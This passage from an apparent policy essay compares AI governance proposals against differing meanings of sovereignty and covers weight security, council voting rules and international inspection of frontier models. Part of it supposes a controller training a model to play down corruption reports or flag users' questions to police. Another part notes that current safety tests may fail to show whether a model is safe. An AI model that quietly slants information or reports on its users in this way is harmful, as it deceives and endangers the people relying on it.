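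How much a ban can achieve therefore depends on how far open-weight models trail the frontier. The best open-weight models are Chinese and trail the best public models by some months. Chatham House describes open models as offering "near-frontier capabilities". The gap varies by task. The open-weight Kimi K2.7 matched Fable 5 on the flaws that alarmed officials in June, but it did not match Mythos 5 at finding flaws in general. Zhipu's model can build cyberattack tools, which shows that open models can acquire dangerous abilities soon after closed ones.

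The gap to the best unreleased models must be larger. Anthropic recently paused the general release of new frontier models and delayed full internal use of one, according to The Straits Times. A government that stops a model from spreading may gain months to secure waterworks and hospitals. But it cannot count on keeping the same abilities from attackers permanently unless it can also stop the developers who are catching up.

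Closed weights are safe only as long as nobody steals them. Anthropic delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to secure its weights and improve the model's alignment. It also found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. Theft would be worse than open release in one respect, because the thieves would have the model and the people defending against it might not.

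### A controller that turns against its users

Suppose a single international project supplies a safe and excellent model to 30 countries. After an election changes the balance on the project's council, a majority votes to cut off a member country that has refused to support a trade policy. That country's hospitals and tax offices have used the model for five years.

If the member has a copy of the weights and enough chips, it can keep its services running and loses only future versions. If the project has kept the weights, the member has to give in or rebuild its services around a worse model. If rival national developers supplied the models instead, the member could look for another supplier, at some cost. If the model had been openly released, the council would have had no access to withdraw.

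National control creates a similar danger at home. A president could have an agency block a company's training run because the company had criticised the government, and justify the block by citing a security risk that outsiders were not allowed to examine. Amodei's defined process would help the company challenge the decision, but a court case might take longer than the company could wait. Under OpenAI's proposal, the companies themselves could agree to raise prices or restrict access in the name of safety, and customers would have no better alternative.

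A controller could also turn against users without cutting them off. It might train the next version to play down reports of corruption, or to flag certain questions to the police. Having their own copy protects users less in this case, because every copy of the new version would contain the same flaw. Users who kept the old version would be safe from it, but most people update their software without reading about the change. The best protection is to have each version inspected by people whom the controller does not employ and cannot dismiss.

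Rules that protect users in this case can cause problems with Heron. Suppose the project has a council of five. If any two members could delay a new release for 60 days, a cautious minority could get more testing done. If withdrawing a model already in use took four votes, a bare majority could not withdraw one to punish a member. But collecting four votes might take too long when attackers were already targeting the waterworks. The council could let its director suspend a model for seven days without a vote, which would limit the damage from both Heron and a hostile director. Seven days without a hospital system could still do serious harm, so each member would want a fallback on its own machines.

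### Which claims to sovereignty each proposal satisfies

| Proposal | Satisfies | Overrides |
|---|---|---|
| Single international project | The European meaning, for members with a vote and a copy | Chinese non-interference, if a majority can bind a state that has not agreed to this; national capacity, if members must close their own projects |
| Amodei's plan | State authority, in any country that adopts it | The user's freedom to run a model that the agency has blocked |
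| OpenAI's proposal | The European wish for several suppliers, in part | State authority, where companies set limits without governments |
| Manchester Compact | State authority, if each government carries out its own checks | Non-interference, if a state must admit foreign experts |
| Rival national developers | Chinese self-reliance and national capacity, for the few that can afford it | Nothing directly, but other countries remain dependent |
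| Open release | The open-source meaning, and much of the European one | A state's power to withdraw a model, and an Indigenous people's veto over data used in it |

Amodei's plan would leave European users exposed to American decisions. If an American agency blocked a model, even through a fair procedure, a Dutch ministry would lose access to it without having had a vote. The Netherlands, like any other state, could adopt the same law and block models itself, but the power to make models available would stay with the countries that have developers.

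OpenAI's proposal is unusual because it gives the main decision to companies, which none of the five meanings treats as sovereign. Altman and Brockman do say that society must decide how far AI should exceed human intelligence. Governments could write the agreed limits into law, which would make the proposal look much more like Amodei's.

None of the six proposals gives Indigenous peoples authority over training data. Central development could make that authority easier to assert, because an organization such as Te Hiku Media would negotiate with one developer instead of dozens, but it would have no alternative if that developer refused. Open release would be the worst outcome for a people whose recordings were used without consent, because the developer could not withdraw the model even if it wanted to.

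### Inspection and non-interference

Any international limit needs a way to check compliance. The Chinese meaning of sovereignty causes the most difficulty here, since a state that wants no outside authority over its internet and AI will not readily let foreigners examine its best models. The United States would also be reluctant, because it rejects global governance of AI and few of its officials would want Chinese inspectors examining models at American companies such as Anthropic.

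International inspection can be compatible with non-interference if the inspected state consents. China has ratified the Chemical Weapons Convention, under which international inspectors visit chemical plants on its territory. It exercised its sovereignty by agreeing to these visits, much as European states did when they agreed to common courts. Non-interference forbids inspections that a state has not accepted, so the practical question is which inspections China and the United States would each accept.

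AI inspections may have to be more intrusive than visits to a chemical plant. Amodei calls embedded evaluators the key step in making commitments verifiable. They would check training methods as well as finished models, because a company could obey a rule about releases while breaking one about research. To verify Anthropic's 14-day wait, for instance, an evaluator would need records of which models the company's researchers had used and for what. A foreign inspector with the same access would see trade secrets and possibly military work.

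Amodei's preferred limit on AI development makes international checks harder. In September he considered two ways to slow progress, capping the compute used for capabilities research and blocking models that passed capability thresholds without adequate safety and security. Parekh reports that he now prefers the thresholds because they reward companies for making models safer. That is a good reason within one country, but foreign governments can test a model's abilities only if someone lets them use it, whereas they can estimate a data centre's size from its buildings and electricity supply. Even the cap would require some access, because a data centre looks the same from outside whether its chips are used for research or for serving customers.

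Evidence that inspection works is limited so far. Anthropic agreed in October to let METR assess its models and safety practices, and within weeks METR had published its finding on how much AI was speeding up the company's progress. This shows that outsiders can learn something important from inside a frontier company. But Anthropic had invited METR, and its chief executive was campaigning for inspections, so a developer with something to hide would be a harder test.

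Access also does not guarantee that inspectors can tell whether a model is safe. Britain's AI Security Institute said in November that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable proof they will work for more powerful systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). Inspectors could therefore be more confident that a developer had run the agreed tests than that the model was safe. A single international project would face the same limitation because it would have to rely on the same tests.

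Mistrust is another obstacle. Amodei wants the United States to coordinate with China on safety while keeping its export controls, and says that authoritarian states must not build AI first. A Chinese official could reasonably suspect that inspections were meant to preserve an American lead. Amodei could reply that both countries would suffer if either lost control of a model, but that supports sharing information about accidents more directly than it supports opening laboratories to inspectors.

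The United States and China have started with AI incident reporting. Amodei's November essay welcomes White House steps to establish a hotline for this. A hotline does not require either side to admit inspectors, so it fits non-interference well, but each government decides what to report. Next, each country could appoint its own inspectors and let the other's specialists watch agreed tests on a finished model, without seeing its weights or training data. That would fall well short of what Amodei wants from American companies, but it would let the Manchester Compact's independent experts carry out some checks in both countries, if Britain can get both governments to agree on who counts as independent.
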